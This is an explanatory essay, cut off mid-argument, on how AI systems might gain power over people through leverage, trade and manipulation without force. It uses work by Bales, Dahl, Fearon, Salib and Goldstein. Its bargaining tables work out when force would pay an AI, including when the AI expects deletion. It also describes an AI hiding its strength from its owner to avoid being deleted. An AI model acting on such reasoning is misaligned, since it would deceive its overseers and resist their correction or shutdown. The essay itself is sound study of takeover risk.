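# How an AI system could gain power over people by economic means and manipulation, without force

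## What it means to have power over people

An artificial intelligence (AI) system might one day direct much of what people do without hurting or threatening anyone. People could depend on it for their work or medical care, and so do what it asks. It could own so much, or dominate a market so thoroughly, that others have to accept its terms. It could also change people's beliefs so that they choose what suits it. These possibilities are part of a wider debate about AI takeover, a scenario in which AI systems seize power from humanity.

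The idea that an AI system might not need weapons to gain power over people is at least a decade old. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed social manipulation and economic productivity among the strategic capacities an advanced AI might have. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales asked what would follow for humans if AI systems did become powerful, which he thought other writers had comparatively neglected. He allowed that AI systems might get their way through "economic levers and social manipulation", and added that the argument that humans would be disempowered becomes more complex if they do. One reason is that "power" has more than one meaning.

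### Power-to and power-over

Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things. Money and technology provide it. A hermit with a well-stocked cabin and a good boat has a fair amount of power-to but no influence over anyone else.

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl wrote that one party has power over another to the extent that it can get the other to do something the other would not otherwise do. He imagined standing on a street corner and "commanding" passing drivers to keep to the right-hand side of the road. They all do, but nobody would say he has power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman does have power over drivers if he sends them left or right at a junction where most would otherwise go straight ahead.

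Dahl put a number on the difference. Let p₁ be the probability that the other party does the thing if you act, and p₂ the probability that it does the thing if you don't. The amount of your power is then

M = p₁ − p₂

His example was a student, Jones, who has about a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request doesn't change that chance, so M is zero. A threat to fail Jones in the course raises it to about 99 in 100, so M is 0.98.

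The number means little by itself. Dahl wanted a full statement of power to give its base (the right to fail a student), its means (the threat) and its scope (Jones's holiday reading) along with the amount. "This AI has power over the company" means almost nothing until someone specifies which decisions the AI affects, and how. There is also no good way to add up power across scopes. Dahl could get ten students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the local police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. He thought any answer to the question of who had more power would be arbitrary.

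In practice, p₂, the probability that people would have acted the same way without the influence, is hard to estimate. If a company's software recommends a merger and the board then approves it, the software had power over the board only if the board would otherwise have been less likely to approve, and nobody can observe what the board would have done without the recommendation. The person who gives the orders may also not be the one whose influence shaped them. Dahl described a company president whose top officials carry out every new policy at once, but it turns out that the head of the sales department brought each policy to him first. An AI adviser could be in the sales chief's position without ever giving an order.

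Dahl limited his definition of power to relations among people, including groups and governments. Bales applies it to AI systems, and it seems to fit them too, since it requires only that an actor's conduct come before the response and have some connection with it. The actor does not have to intend the result.

Having power over people does not always disempower them. Bales takes an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, whose article *Rethinking Power* (1998) criticised accounts of power that cover only domination or only empowerment. An honourable basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays in which position. The players do many things they would not otherwise do, so by Dahl's measure the coach has a lot of power over them. But they have consented to it, and the coach uses it to improve their skills and further their careers, so it would be odd to call them disempowered.

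### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

Bales calls illegitimate power-over *domination*, and the coach does not have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives the everyday example of warehouse and delivery workers managed by an algorithm, which assigns their workloads and cuts their paid hours or dismisses them if they miss its targets. Typically they have no way to contest its decisions. A strict coach may control a player's day just as closely, so the amount of control cannot explain the difference between the two cases. Philosophers disagree about what makes power illegitimate, though one plausible mark is that the holder can use it against people's interests without having to answer to them. They also disagree about whether such an algorithm can itself dominate, or only the people who act through it.

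Another dispute concerns unused power. On one prominent view, a person who could interfere with you at will already dominates you, even if he kindly leaves you alone. Bales thinks that sufficiently capable AI systems in control of armies and economies would plausibly dominate humans in this sense even if they never gave an order. This view makes it rather easy to conclude that AI would dominate humans, and he concentrates on *active* domination, where the system exercises its power.

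*Incapacitation* is the loss of people's capacity to build good day-to-day lives, which includes getting food and shelter, forming friendships, and doing things they find meaningful. For example, if a bank closes a man's account by mistake, he cannot receive his wages, pay the rent, or buy a train ticket to see his family. This is a loss of power-to, and because nobody is giving him orders, it may not involve anyone having power over him.

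*Disenfranchisement* is the loss of humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. On a small scale, it would resemble a town where an outside administrator sets the budget and decides what gets built, whatever the residents say at public meetings. The residents may still live very comfortably. Bales applies the term to the species as a whole, so humanity is disenfranchised only when AI systems make those decisions instead of humans. A world under a single human dictator would not count, however grim it might be, because a human would still be in control.

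A claim that AI will "disempower humanity" could mean any of these, and evidence for one may not support another. The comfortable town has lost its say but kept its daily life, while the opposite is true of the man and his bank. Bales mostly leaves open how bad each loss would be, though he points out that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from a democracy losing it.

Humans could also lose influence even if no AI sought it. If AI replaced people throughout the economy, culture and the state, humans might lose control over decisions as a side effect, which is called *gradual disempowerment*. This could leave people in much the same position as a takeover would, but one can argue that it could happen without assuming anything about what AI systems want.

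### Four ways to change a supplier's terms

Suppose a bakery buys its flour from a mill and pays within thirty days. It would like sixty. The mill would rather not.

*Force* is physical violence, the seizure or destruction of what people need, or the threat of any of these. The bakery would be using force if it sent men to wreck the mill's delivery vans, or if it let the mill know that it could.

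A bakery might point out to a mill that it buys four-fifths of the mill's flour and could buy elsewhere. This is *leverage*, the power over others that comes from being able to withhold something they depend on. The bakery's leverage depends on the mill's *outside option*, meaning the best the mill can do if it stops selling to the bakery. If three other bakeries would take the flour tomorrow at the same price, the bakery has almost no leverage.

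Or the bakery might use *persuasion*, which means changing minds by giving reasons that people can inspect and reject. It might open its books to show the mill that paying later would let it build a second oven and order more flour. The mill can check the figures and still refuse.

Finally, it might forge a letter from a rival mill offering sixty days. This is *manipulation*, which changes beliefs or choices by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment. The letter imitates leverage, because the mill gives in to a threat to leave that the bakery could never have carried out.

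Suppose each method raises the chance that the mill agrees from 5 per cent to 90. Dahl's M, which measures that increase, is then 0.85 in all four cases. The cases differ in the means the bakery uses, and so in how the mill can respond. The mill can call the police if the bakery uses force, look for other customers if it uses leverage, and say no if it only tries to persuade. It can't do anything about the forged letter until it suspects something.

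None of the four labels is enough to determine whether the bakery has done wrong, because leverage is common in ordinary commerce and a police officer may use force properly.

### Where the lines blur

Researchers who test AI models draw a similar line between persuasion and manipulation. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the target's scrutiny, while manipulation, which includes deception, deliberately bypasses or weakens the target's capacity to reason. An earlier paper, *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), concedes that this distinction is hard to sustain in practice because many conversations contain some of each. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it contentious. It is unclear, for example, whether the bakery manipulates the mill if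 it shows only true figures but leaves out the quarter in which it paid late. Similarly, a surgeon has to describe an operation as having either a 90 per cent survival rate or a 10 per cent fatality rate, and some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree when they hear the survival rate.

Pressure is also hard to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes three families of theory, on which manipulation bypasses or undermines reason, tricks people, or pressures them in ways that fall short of coercion. Nagging fits only the last, and so does emotional blackmail, where someone makes clear that he will sulk or withdraw his friendship unless he gets his way. Emotional blackmail involves no deceit, and the target usually knows what is happening. If manipulation means deceiving people or bypassing their judgment, emotional blackmail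 fits better under leverage, because the target depends on a friendship that the other person threatens to withdraw.

Blackmail is harder to classify. The blackmailer uses no force and may tell no lies. He threatens to break a silence the victim depends on, so the mechanism is leverage. Yet most people would consider it closer to robbery than to bargaining over the price of flour. *Coercion*, by the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, explains one way to account for this. Reporting a crime to the police is legitimate, but threatening to report it unless the criminal enrols in a clinical trial ties the report to an unrelated demand. On some theories, that improper connection is enough to make the proposal coercive. Other theories define coercion without moral judgments, by the pressure itself or by the difference in power between the two parties. Scott Anderson's *Coercion as enforcement* lists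 blackmail, along with economic coercion, among the puzzle cases for a theory of coercion.

The threat to cut off a vital service is the borderline case between leverage and force that matters most for AI. An electricity company might tell a hospital to sign a worse contract or lose its supply. The company would only be withholding a service, which suggests leverage, but patients would die, which suggests force. On Kiener's account, a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off, which has to be judged against a baseline. The philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished two baselines: what would normally happen, and what morally ought to happen. If the hospital has paid for its electricity, or the law obliges the company to supply it, then cutting the supply takes something that already belongs to the hospital. That is close to seizure, and threatening it is close to force. If the contract has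 simply run out and the company wants a higher price, the threat is leverage, though still alarming.

The two baselines, what normally happens and what people have a right to, can diverge over time. If an AI system has run a city's logistics for free for ten years, its services have become part of what normally happens there, even if nobody has a right to them. If the system withdrew them, the city would be far worse off by the first baseline, but the withdrawal might wrong no one by the second.

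Whether an exchange is peaceful may also depend on how the weaker party came to have no other option. If a system sabotages the hospital's generators and then sells it electricity, the sale looks like trade, but the sabotage was force. Kiener reports a milder version from David Zimmerman, who argued that an offer can coerce when the person making it actively keeps the other from something better, as when an employer offers someone a poorly paid job while preventing him from finding work elsewhere.

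### Why an AI might go after money at all

The argument that AI systems would seek power starts from the claim that some of them will be goal-driven, choosing actions because those actions promote a goal. Bales, who sets out the argument but doubts parts of it, mentions two ways this could happen: people might build such systems on purpose, because it is useful to be able to give AI a goal, or the trait might emerge in training. According to the argument, these systems would seek money and other general-purpose means whatever their goals were. This reasoning is called *instrumental convergence*. In a 2012 article, Bostrom argued that certain things raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Money is an obvious candidate because it helps with goals as different as curing malaria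 and cornering the tin market. More money is usually more useful, at least to a system with a *broadly-scoped goal*, one that covers long times and large scales so that extra resources always serve it. Bales contrasts a stock-trading system told to make money without limit with one told to say, within the next minute, whether a particular trade is a good idea, a task for which a fortune is of little use.

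As Bales notes, this is a claim about power-to. The thesis predicts that AI systems will seek power-to, and everyone's power-to can grow at once. A researcher who cures a cancer gets rich, and the patients gain years in which to do what they like. So it doesn't follow from the thesis that humans will lose power as AI systems gain it. To show that they will, one has to say how the AI would use its means, or what it would take from others in acquiring them.

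David Thorstad (2026) disputes this expectation in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that much follows from this. Money would serve many of his own goals, he observes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent with several values may decline something useful if getting it would sacrifice too much of what else it values. Even an agent that does pursue power may want only a moderate amount. The argument for catastrophe requires agents that pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments do not establish that AI systems would do this.

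Thorstad is less convincing when he turns to present-day systems. He told the language model GPT-4o to cure cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone alive with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. A model's answer in conversation is weak evidence of how an agent would act over months with a budget. Still, his objection about degree does not rely on this example, and it is weaker against a claim about money than against a claim about world domination.

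In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) gives a qualified defence of the claim that power is instrumentally convergent. He supposes that we know nothing about an agent's final goals and treats them as if drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. Something is instrumentally convergent, roughly, if a rational agent with such goals would more likely than not pursue it. Power meets this test to some degree on several definitions. But the result may not predict much, because we often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing what it wants. If a system must choose between a large sum of money and the trust of a thousand officials, which one gives it more power may depend on its goals.

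Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because he doubts some steps in the argument and partly because he expects people to act against the risk. Tarsney thinks the instrumental convergence thesis is more predictive for agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. A trading program with some capital and many competitors is far from having such a chance. Instrumental convergence therefore gives some reason to expect such a system to seek money, but little guidance about what it would do to get it.

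## Why the argument is simpler when force is assumed

Suppose that some AI systems do seek power-to and end up with a great deal of it. Bales grants this for the sake of argument and asks whether people would lose power as a result. The quickest argument that they would goes like this:

1. AI systems will gain power.
2. Whenever one party gains power, another party loses it.
3. So humans will lose power.

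The word "power" changes its meaning between the first line and the second, and no single meaning makes both lines plausible. The first line rests on instrumental convergence, which concerns power-to, but the second line is false of power-to. The second line is true of domination, since domination requires someone to dominate, but so far there is no reason to think that AI systems will dominate anyone.

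Bales describes the second line as the claim that power has a "dual nature". He avoids the more familiar term "zero-sum", which suggests that gains and losses come in the same units. If a foreman makes a worker skip her lunch break, she loses half an hour's rest and he gains some output. It isn't obvious how to subtract one from the other.

Tarsney gives an example in which several people hold absolute power at once. They are ordering a pizza together and all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if any of them suggested something else, the others would agree. So each of them could get any pizza by suggesting it. Their power conflicts only if they want different things and stop deferring to each other, because then one of them can get anchovies only if the others can't veto the choice. Tarsney leaves open exactly when seeking power for oneself means disempowering others.

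People can also lose power without any AI gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It argues that enough disruption by AI could deprive people of this ability even if no AI gained it. For example, a faulty system could scramble a country's food deliveries.

Bales therefore finds two better arguments. One is that AI systems will come to dominate people. The other is that they will disempower people while acquiring or using power-to, for instance by taking resources that people need.

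### Labour and threats

An AI system that only wants power-to might still want power over people, and Bales gives two reasons why. The first is their labour. If a system needs copper from a mine in Chile and cannot dig it up itself, being able to direct the miners is part of being able to get copper. The second is self-protection, since people left free to do as they like might shut the system down or build a rival to it. A system can have one reason without the other. If robots ran the mine, the system would have no use for miners, but it might still want power over the government, which could cut off its electricity.

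Suppose an AI system posts armed drones at the gate of a copper mine and orders the miners to work. They do what they would not otherwise do, against their interests, which is domination on any plausible theory. If the system instead bought the mine and paid good wages, two views that Bales finds in Allen's work would disagree about whether it dominated the miners. On one view, power over someone is domination unless the holder uses it in order to benefit that person. The system wants copper, so any power it has over the miners is domination, however well it pays. On the other view, there is no domination if the miners do in fact benefit.

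Bales prefers the first view, but it has the awkward implication that many human employers also dominate their workers, since they too want the copper. Domination by an AI employer would then not be unusual. On the second view, anyone who predicts domination has to show that AI systems will use their power in ways that leave people worse off. This is easiest to show by arguing that they will use force.

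### The Goldilocks zone

Both reasons disappear if the system is capable enough. It has no use for people's labour if it does every job better than they do, and no need to restrain them if they cannot hurt it. But a system that is too weak cannot control people. The argument from power-over therefore works only if AI systems are in what Bales calls the *Goldilocks zone*, strong enough to control people but weak enough to need their labour or be hurt by them.

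If AI improves fairly smoothly, it should pass through the zone. But Bales allows that the zone may not exist, because any system able to control large numbers of people might already be too capable to need or fear them. Or a system might disempower people on its way through the zone and then leave them alone once they had nothing it wanted. Even many AI systems at different levels of capability would not guarantee that people lose power, because the most capable systems might decide what happens to people, and those in the zone might prefer other AI systems as workers.

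Capability probably isn't a single scale, which weakens these doubts. Bales notes that a system could be good at the things that let it seize power and bad at others. In *Self-sufficient AI*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes the point at which AI would no longer need people. Even if every human died, the AI systems and their robots could keep the power stations running, make new chips and go on copying themselves indefinitely. She thinks AI will more likely than not reach that point within ten years. But she also finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world before reaching it, and keep control while still depending on people for important physical work.

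In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robotics, disagree about how long that dependence would last. Lee's median estimate is fifty years. He can imagine an AI running a whole society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly what it says. He thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. Cotra suggests that an AI population might need only thousands of people. Lee thinks tens of millions is more likely, because the jobs that robots can't finish are spread around the world. If the AI needs something from a particular mine in Chile, for example, someone has to be at that mine.

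So the zone probably exists, at least for labour, and if Lee is right it could last for decades. But this poses a problem for the argument from force, because an AI system that needs millions of people to climb telephone poles and work in crawl spaces has a reason to keep them healthy and willing. Those people could also withhold their labour. Bales wonders whether the balance of capabilities in the zone would favour trade over force. He doesn't think it has to, and history has plenty of examples of forced labour.

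### Broad and narrow goals

An AI system with power over people might not harm them much. The miners could live well on their wages. To stop people from threatening it, the system might only have to keep a few dangerous technologies away from them, as governments already do. How much further it would go depends on its goal.

If an AI system's goal is to deliver one year's order of copper, it has no reason to keep the miners underground once it has the copper, and little reason at any point to care who will govern Chile in fifty years. If its goal is to have as much copper as possible, for ever, it benefits from adding an hour to every shift and from preventing even a one-day strike. Bales concludes that systems with broadly-scoped goals might extract as much work as they could and treat even minor interference as a threat, which could incapacitate people. Such systems would also have a motive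 to disenfranchise humanity, in order to direct civilisation's resources towards their goal.

Bales counts a goal as narrow only if the system doesn't care about tiny improvements in its chance of success. Otherwise, a system with a 99.9 per cent chance of delivering its order might have reason to take over the port, the railway and the government to raise that chance slightly. He also mentions two ways in which narrow goals could still lead to disenfranchisement. If seizing control of civilisation were easy enough, a coalition of systems might sign a binding contract to do it and use that control to pursue all their goals. Or many systems, each using a little power, might together leave people with hardly any influence, even if none of them aimed to.

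Broad goals also support the argument that AI systems could disempower people without directing them. A system whose goals always call for more resources might take the land and energy that people live on. It could do this even if people were neither useful nor a threat to it, so this argument does not depend on the Goldilocks zone. Taking what people need is force, but Bales also describes a milder outcome in which humans keep most of the Earth's resources and live well, while AI systems use the rest of the galaxy to build their own civilisation. This would largely disenfranchise humanity, which would have no say in most of what happened, but it might not incapacitate anyone.

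Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will have broadly scoped goals. Current systems have trouble sticking to any goal for long. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, describes how models working on tasks that take hours lose track of earlier decisions, report unfinished work as done, or drift from their original goal.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They gave models the same question at least thirty times and split the error into two parts:

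error = bias² + variance

A model's error has a consistent part, called bias, as when it picks the same wrong answer every time, and an inconsistent part, called variance. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, so it ranges from 0 to 1. It rose on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When asked a question about disconnection, the model Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time. The researchers expect future AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it steadily pursues a goal nobody intended.

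This is some evidence against broadly-scoped goals emerging by accident, but it is limited. The main models date from 2025, and the tasks were far shorter than running a business. Combining several attempts at a task made the errors less incoherent, and a system with a large budget could also combine attempts. Error-incoherence measures a share of the error rather than its amount, so a model can become more incoherent while making fewer mistakes. Someone might also give a system a broad goal on purpose. If a firm tells its trading system to make money without limit, the danger is that the system will do what the firm asked, which would not count as an error.

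### The two arguments side by side

With these pieces in place, the arguments with and without force can run in parallel.

| Step | With force | Without force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some AI systems will pursue goals that do not include respect for human flourishing. | The same. |
| 2 | These systems will acquire a great deal of power-to. | They will acquire it by means short of force, such as earning money, and will keep it. |
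| 3 | They will be able to control people, and will still need their labour or fear their interference. | The same. |
| 4 | Force will be the most effective way to get the labour and remove the threat. | Trade, leverage or manipulation will be more effective. |
| 5 | So they will compel people to act against their interests. | People will depend on them too heavily to refuse their terms, or they will manipulate people into the decisions they want. |
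| 6 | People will fail to fight them off. | People will fail to take the power back, for example through the law or by switching to a competitor. |
| 7 | Compelling people against their interests is domination. | Power that AI systems gain in this way is illegitimate and not part of a fair exchange. |
| 8 | If their goals are broadly scoped, they are likely to incapacitate and disenfranchise people as well. | The same, if their power reaches far enough. |

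Bales does not set out the right-hand column. He says only that one would have to discuss why and how economic relationships with AI would disempower people. As a human parallel, he mentions that critics already accuse the Bretton Woods institutions (the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank) and China's Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of infrastructure projects abroad, of being ways to wield power over other countries.

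The columns differ most at steps 5 and 7. With force, step 5 follows from step 4, and step 7 needs hardly any defence. The drones at the mine gate show both that the miners are doing what they otherwise wouldn't and that this is against their interests. Without force, each of these steps needs its own evidence. Step 5 no longer follows from step 4, because an AI system might prefer to trade and still have nothing that people can't get elsewhere. Step 7 is open to dispute, since a well-paid miner may be glad of the job.

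An AI system gaining power without force is not less likely just because it is harder to argue for. The argument from force is simpler, but it requires AI systems to win a fight against people who know they have an enemy.

Anyone who predicts disempowerment without force has six questions to answer, and all of them apply to the example of the mine. One is about *motive*, or whether the system would rather buy the mine than seize it. Another is about *resources*, or whether it could acquire a mine, or get someone to hold one on its behalf, and then keep it. A third is whether it would have *leverage*. It would have leverage over the miners if they could not find other work, and over the government if the country had no other buyer for its copper. A fourth is about *manipulation*, such as lying to the miners about the dust in the tunnels or deceiving a minister into signing a bad contract.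 Bales notes that shaping people's preferences and beliefs is itself a way of exercising power. The argument needs only one of leverage and manipulation.

The fifth question is whether people could *take the power back*. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and will never have a realistic way to regain it. Dependence on AI need not lead to this. If Chile can still revoke the mining licence and find someone else to run the mine, it has not permanently lost control of its copper. The sixth question is *legitimacy*. If the miners and the government agreed to the system's terms and are better off, it is unclear whether anyone has been wronged.

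These questions are easy to overlook when an argument doesn't specify how an AI would gain power. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Leonard Dung reasons that disempowering humanity would be useful for many misaligned goals, meaning goals that conflict with what people intended, and that AI systems with such goals will therefore try to do it. He concludes that if an AI is capable of disempowering humanity by 2100 and tries to, it will succeed. This conclusion depends heavily on what "capable" means. If the AI uses force, it must be able to win a fight, but without force it must at least have resources and either leverage over people or the ability to manipulate them, and people must be unable to undo the result.

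Bales closes with ten claims that matter to the case for radical disempowerment. Seven concern the systems' goals, the Goldilocks zone, the advantages of force, and how gaining power-to can deprive others of theirs. The other three are that AI systems will be much more capable than humans at relevant tasks, that they will outnumber humans, and that people will voluntarily hand them substantial power. Radical disempowerment could happen without all ten being true, and would not be certain if they were.

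Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the writers most worried about takeover, imagine radically capable systems that have broadly scoped goals and pursue power without limit. Bales thinks the case for human disempowerment is relatively strong if they are right, but he finds the existing arguments for these assumptions speculative. He suspects that such thin evidence should make people sceptical of takeover, but he argues only for the weaker conclusion that the matter is unsettled.

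## When trade and influence would serve an AI better than force

An AI system that wanted copper could seize a mine or buy one. Its choice would depend on what it expected to lose and gain from each option. Political scientists have long studied how states make the same choice.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why wars keep happening when both sides know beforehand that they will lose lives and wealth. Two states that fight over a province end up with some division of it, and both would have been better off agreeing to that division at the start, without the losses. An explanation of war therefore has to show why a state couldn't do at least as well from a deal, as well as what it could gain by fighting.

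Fearon imagines two players dividing $100. They can keep any split they agree on, or they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of the whole sum. Fighting is worth 50 − 20 = $30 to each player, so every split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 is better for both than a fight. In general, let the stake be 1, let A win with probability p, and let fighting cost the two sides c_A and c_B. Then both sides prefer peace if A's share x satisfies

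p − c_A < x < p + c_B

This is the *bargaining range*. Its width equals the total losses from fighting, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. If A gets stronger, the range moves in A's favour but doesn't close.

Fearon assumes that the sides can divide the stake, and that neither prefers an even chance of everything to a certain half. He defends the second assumption by arguing that a leader who liked such gambles would probably lose the state. But an AI system might prefer to gamble if its goal requires a project that takes 90% of the stake, because a certain half would be almost useless to it. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that even then both sides would prefer some agreements to war, because fighting still wastes something. They could draw lots at the same odds as the war, much as Mafia families have apparently shared out construction contracts.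 But the loser of the draw could still start the war.

### What force is worth to an AI system

Now put an AI system in the place of one of the states. The stake is 100. Using force costs 10 whether or not it works, and failure costs a further 40, because people would shut the system down or take away what it already had. Force is then worth

100p − 10 − 40(1 − p)

| Chance of success | Expected winnings | Cost of force | Expected cost of failure | Value of force |
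|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 36 | −36 |
| 60% | 60 | 10 | 16 | 34 |
| 80% | 80 | 10 | 8 | 62 |
| 95% | 95 | 10 | 2 | 83 |

If force has a 60 per cent chance of success, any peaceful share above 34 is better for the system than force, but at 95 per cent it would need a share above 83.

A deal is still possible when the system's chance of success is 95 per cent. If people face the same costs as the system, they expect to lose 43 by fighting, so they would accept any terms. But the system would accept only terms that leave them with 17 at most. The more immediate danger is that an existing arrangement doesn't change as fast as the system does. Suppose the system has a settled share of 50. It prefers peace until its chance of success passes about 71 per cent, and after that it prefers force unless people offer it more. Growing capability is enough to cause this shift, even if the system's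 goals stay the same.

### The case for getting rich instead

By these numbers, a system with a middling chance of winning a fight does better to earn a living. On the optimistic argument, lawful wealth would usually beat takeover even for very capable systems. A system that is better at its work can charge more for it, and there is no obvious level of skill at which takeover becomes more profitable than work. It can spend the money on whatever it likes, including unusual goals. A takeover plan can leak, and each ally it needs makes a leak more likely. Other AI systems might also oppose the plan. They would have property and contracts of their own, and a system that expects newer models to overtake it in a few years has reason to oppose a precedent for seizing property from those who have fallen behind.

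Also, the more a system already owns, the less it can gain by force. If it has lawfully come to own 95 of the 100, force can win it only the other 5, at a cost of 10, so robbery would be a loss even if it were certain to succeed. The system might still accept that loss to be rid of the remaining owners, who might use their 5 to cause trouble. Whether people should object to an AI system owning 95 per cent of everything is a separate question.

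A larger gap in the argument is that it assumes the system can keep what it earns. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein point out that at present it cannot. They consider how people and roughly human-level AI systems would interact under existing law. The company that makes such a system owns it, including all its time and earnings. If the system's goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent, a replacement that overlaps by 80 per cent is worth much more to the company, which therefore has a strong reason to delete or retrain the system it has.

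In the worked example's terms, such a system's peaceful share is close to zero. If it expects nothing from peace, force becomes attractive once the chance of success passes about 36 per cent. If it also expects people to shut it down anyway, failure leaves it no worse off, and the threshold falls to 10 per cent. Salib and Goldstein make the same point about legal penalties, which would hardly deter a system that already expects deletion. This seems right for a badly misaligned system, but it is too bleak for one that shares most of its owner's goals, since that system gets much of what it wants by doing its job. Lawful accumulation serves a system better than takeover only where the law, or some way round it, lets the system accumulate.

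### Whether trade keeps the peace

Salib and Goldstein propose to change this by giving AI systems the right to hold property, make contracts and sue. They see the present relationship as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. An attack by people could be a shutdown or retraining, and an attack by AI systems could be anything that stops people from pursuing their own goals. In their version, where only the order of the payoffs matters, people and AI systems get 3,000 each if neither attacks. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000.

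A contract not to attack would be useless here, because if the AI side broke it, there might be no court left to enforce it. But an ordinary court could enforce small contracts against either side. For example, a system might design a vaccine in return for some computing time. Each exchange leaves both sides a little better off, and they can keep trading as long as both survive. With the payoffs above, the prospect of future trade would have to be worth more than 2,000 to each side for peace to be better than a successful surprise attack.

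Even that might not be enough. A side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. So trade gives a side reason to keep the peace only if it already trusts the other not to attack.

Trade also works only while each side has something to sell. Salib and Goldstein therefore limit their argument to moderately powerful systems, roughly those in Bales's Goldilocks zone. They think comparative advantage could keep people useful for longer than many expect. A system that earns a thousand dollars an hour designing drugs may prefer to pay a person twenty dollars an hour to inspect a warehouse, even if it would do the inspection better. But this holds only if the system's time is scarce. If it can run another copy of itself for less than twenty dollars an hour, it has no reason to hire the person.

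Evidence from states on whether trade prevents war is mixed. In *Make Trade Not War?* (2008), the economists Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig examined military conflicts between 1950 and 2000. Countries that traded more with each other were less likely to fight each other, as one would expect if they stood to lose that trade in a war. But countries that were more open to trade with the world as a whole were more likely to go to war. They argue that a country with many trading partners depends less on any one of them, so it loses less by going to war with that one.

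If this carries over to AI, the fact that a system trades with people isn't very reassuring. A system that can get copper only from Chile would lose a lot by attacking Chile. One that also buys from Peru and Zambia would lose less. If other AI systems could supply everything that people do, a system could end its relations with people entirely and go on trading. States differ from AI systems in many ways, and a statistical pattern among states is a weak guide to a single AI system. But the mechanism is simple enough that it would be odd if it applied only to humans.

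### Why the deal might fail

Fearon gives two main reasons why rational states might miss a deal both would prefer. One is private information. In the $100 example, if each player is certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split can give both that much. They could try to correct each other by talking, but each has an incentive to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, so neither has much reason to believe the other.

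His historical example is the Russo-Japanese War, which began in 1904. Russia refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, largely because its leaders thought Japan was too weak to dare attack. The Japanese knew they were stronger than that, because they had good intelligence on the Russian forces and a clear idea of how much their own army had improved. But the Russians would not have believed them if they had said so, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

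Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects this problem to be unusually bad between people and AI systems. Nobody knows how to turn a benchmark score into a chance of victory, and there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. Many people may also assume that AI systems will always be docile, and so put their own chance of winning at 100 per cent. He adds that both sides may bluff. States in a dispute usually want to look strong, but an AI system might well pretend to be weak if its owner can delete it. People might then learn how strong it was too late to offer it a better deal.

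Better information can make war more likely. Powell points out that in 1939 Britain became more willing to fight Germany as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted. People could likewise become more willing to fight an AI system if they found out that its goals left no room for them. Uncertainty, for its part, doesn't always lead to war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war broke out is rather like explaining why a coin came up heads. Theories of this kind can identify what makes force more attractive to an AI system, but they can't predict whether a given system will use it.

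### The commitment problem

Fearon's other reason is that the two sides may find a good deal but be unable to trust each other to keep it. He imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than face the other in a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise not to. Expecting to meet every day for years doesn't solve the problem, because the one who is betrayed will be dead and unable to retaliate. Salib and Goldstein's answer is, in effect, to make the gunslingers useful to each other, so that each would lose something valuable by killing the other.

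How much usefulness it would take depends on the advantage of striking first. In Fearon's $100 example the two sides' costs add up to $40, so peace could not hold if striking first rather than second raised a player's chance of winning by more than 40 percentage points. An off-switch may create this sort of advantage, because whichever side acts first, people by using it or the system by disabling it, may leave the other unable to act.

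Changes in strength cause the same difficulty more slowly. Suppose people and an AI system share a stake worth 100 a year for ten years. The costs of fighting are the same as before, and the winner of a fight keeps everything from then on. The system has a 60 per cent chance of winning a fight this year and a 95 per cent chance from next year.

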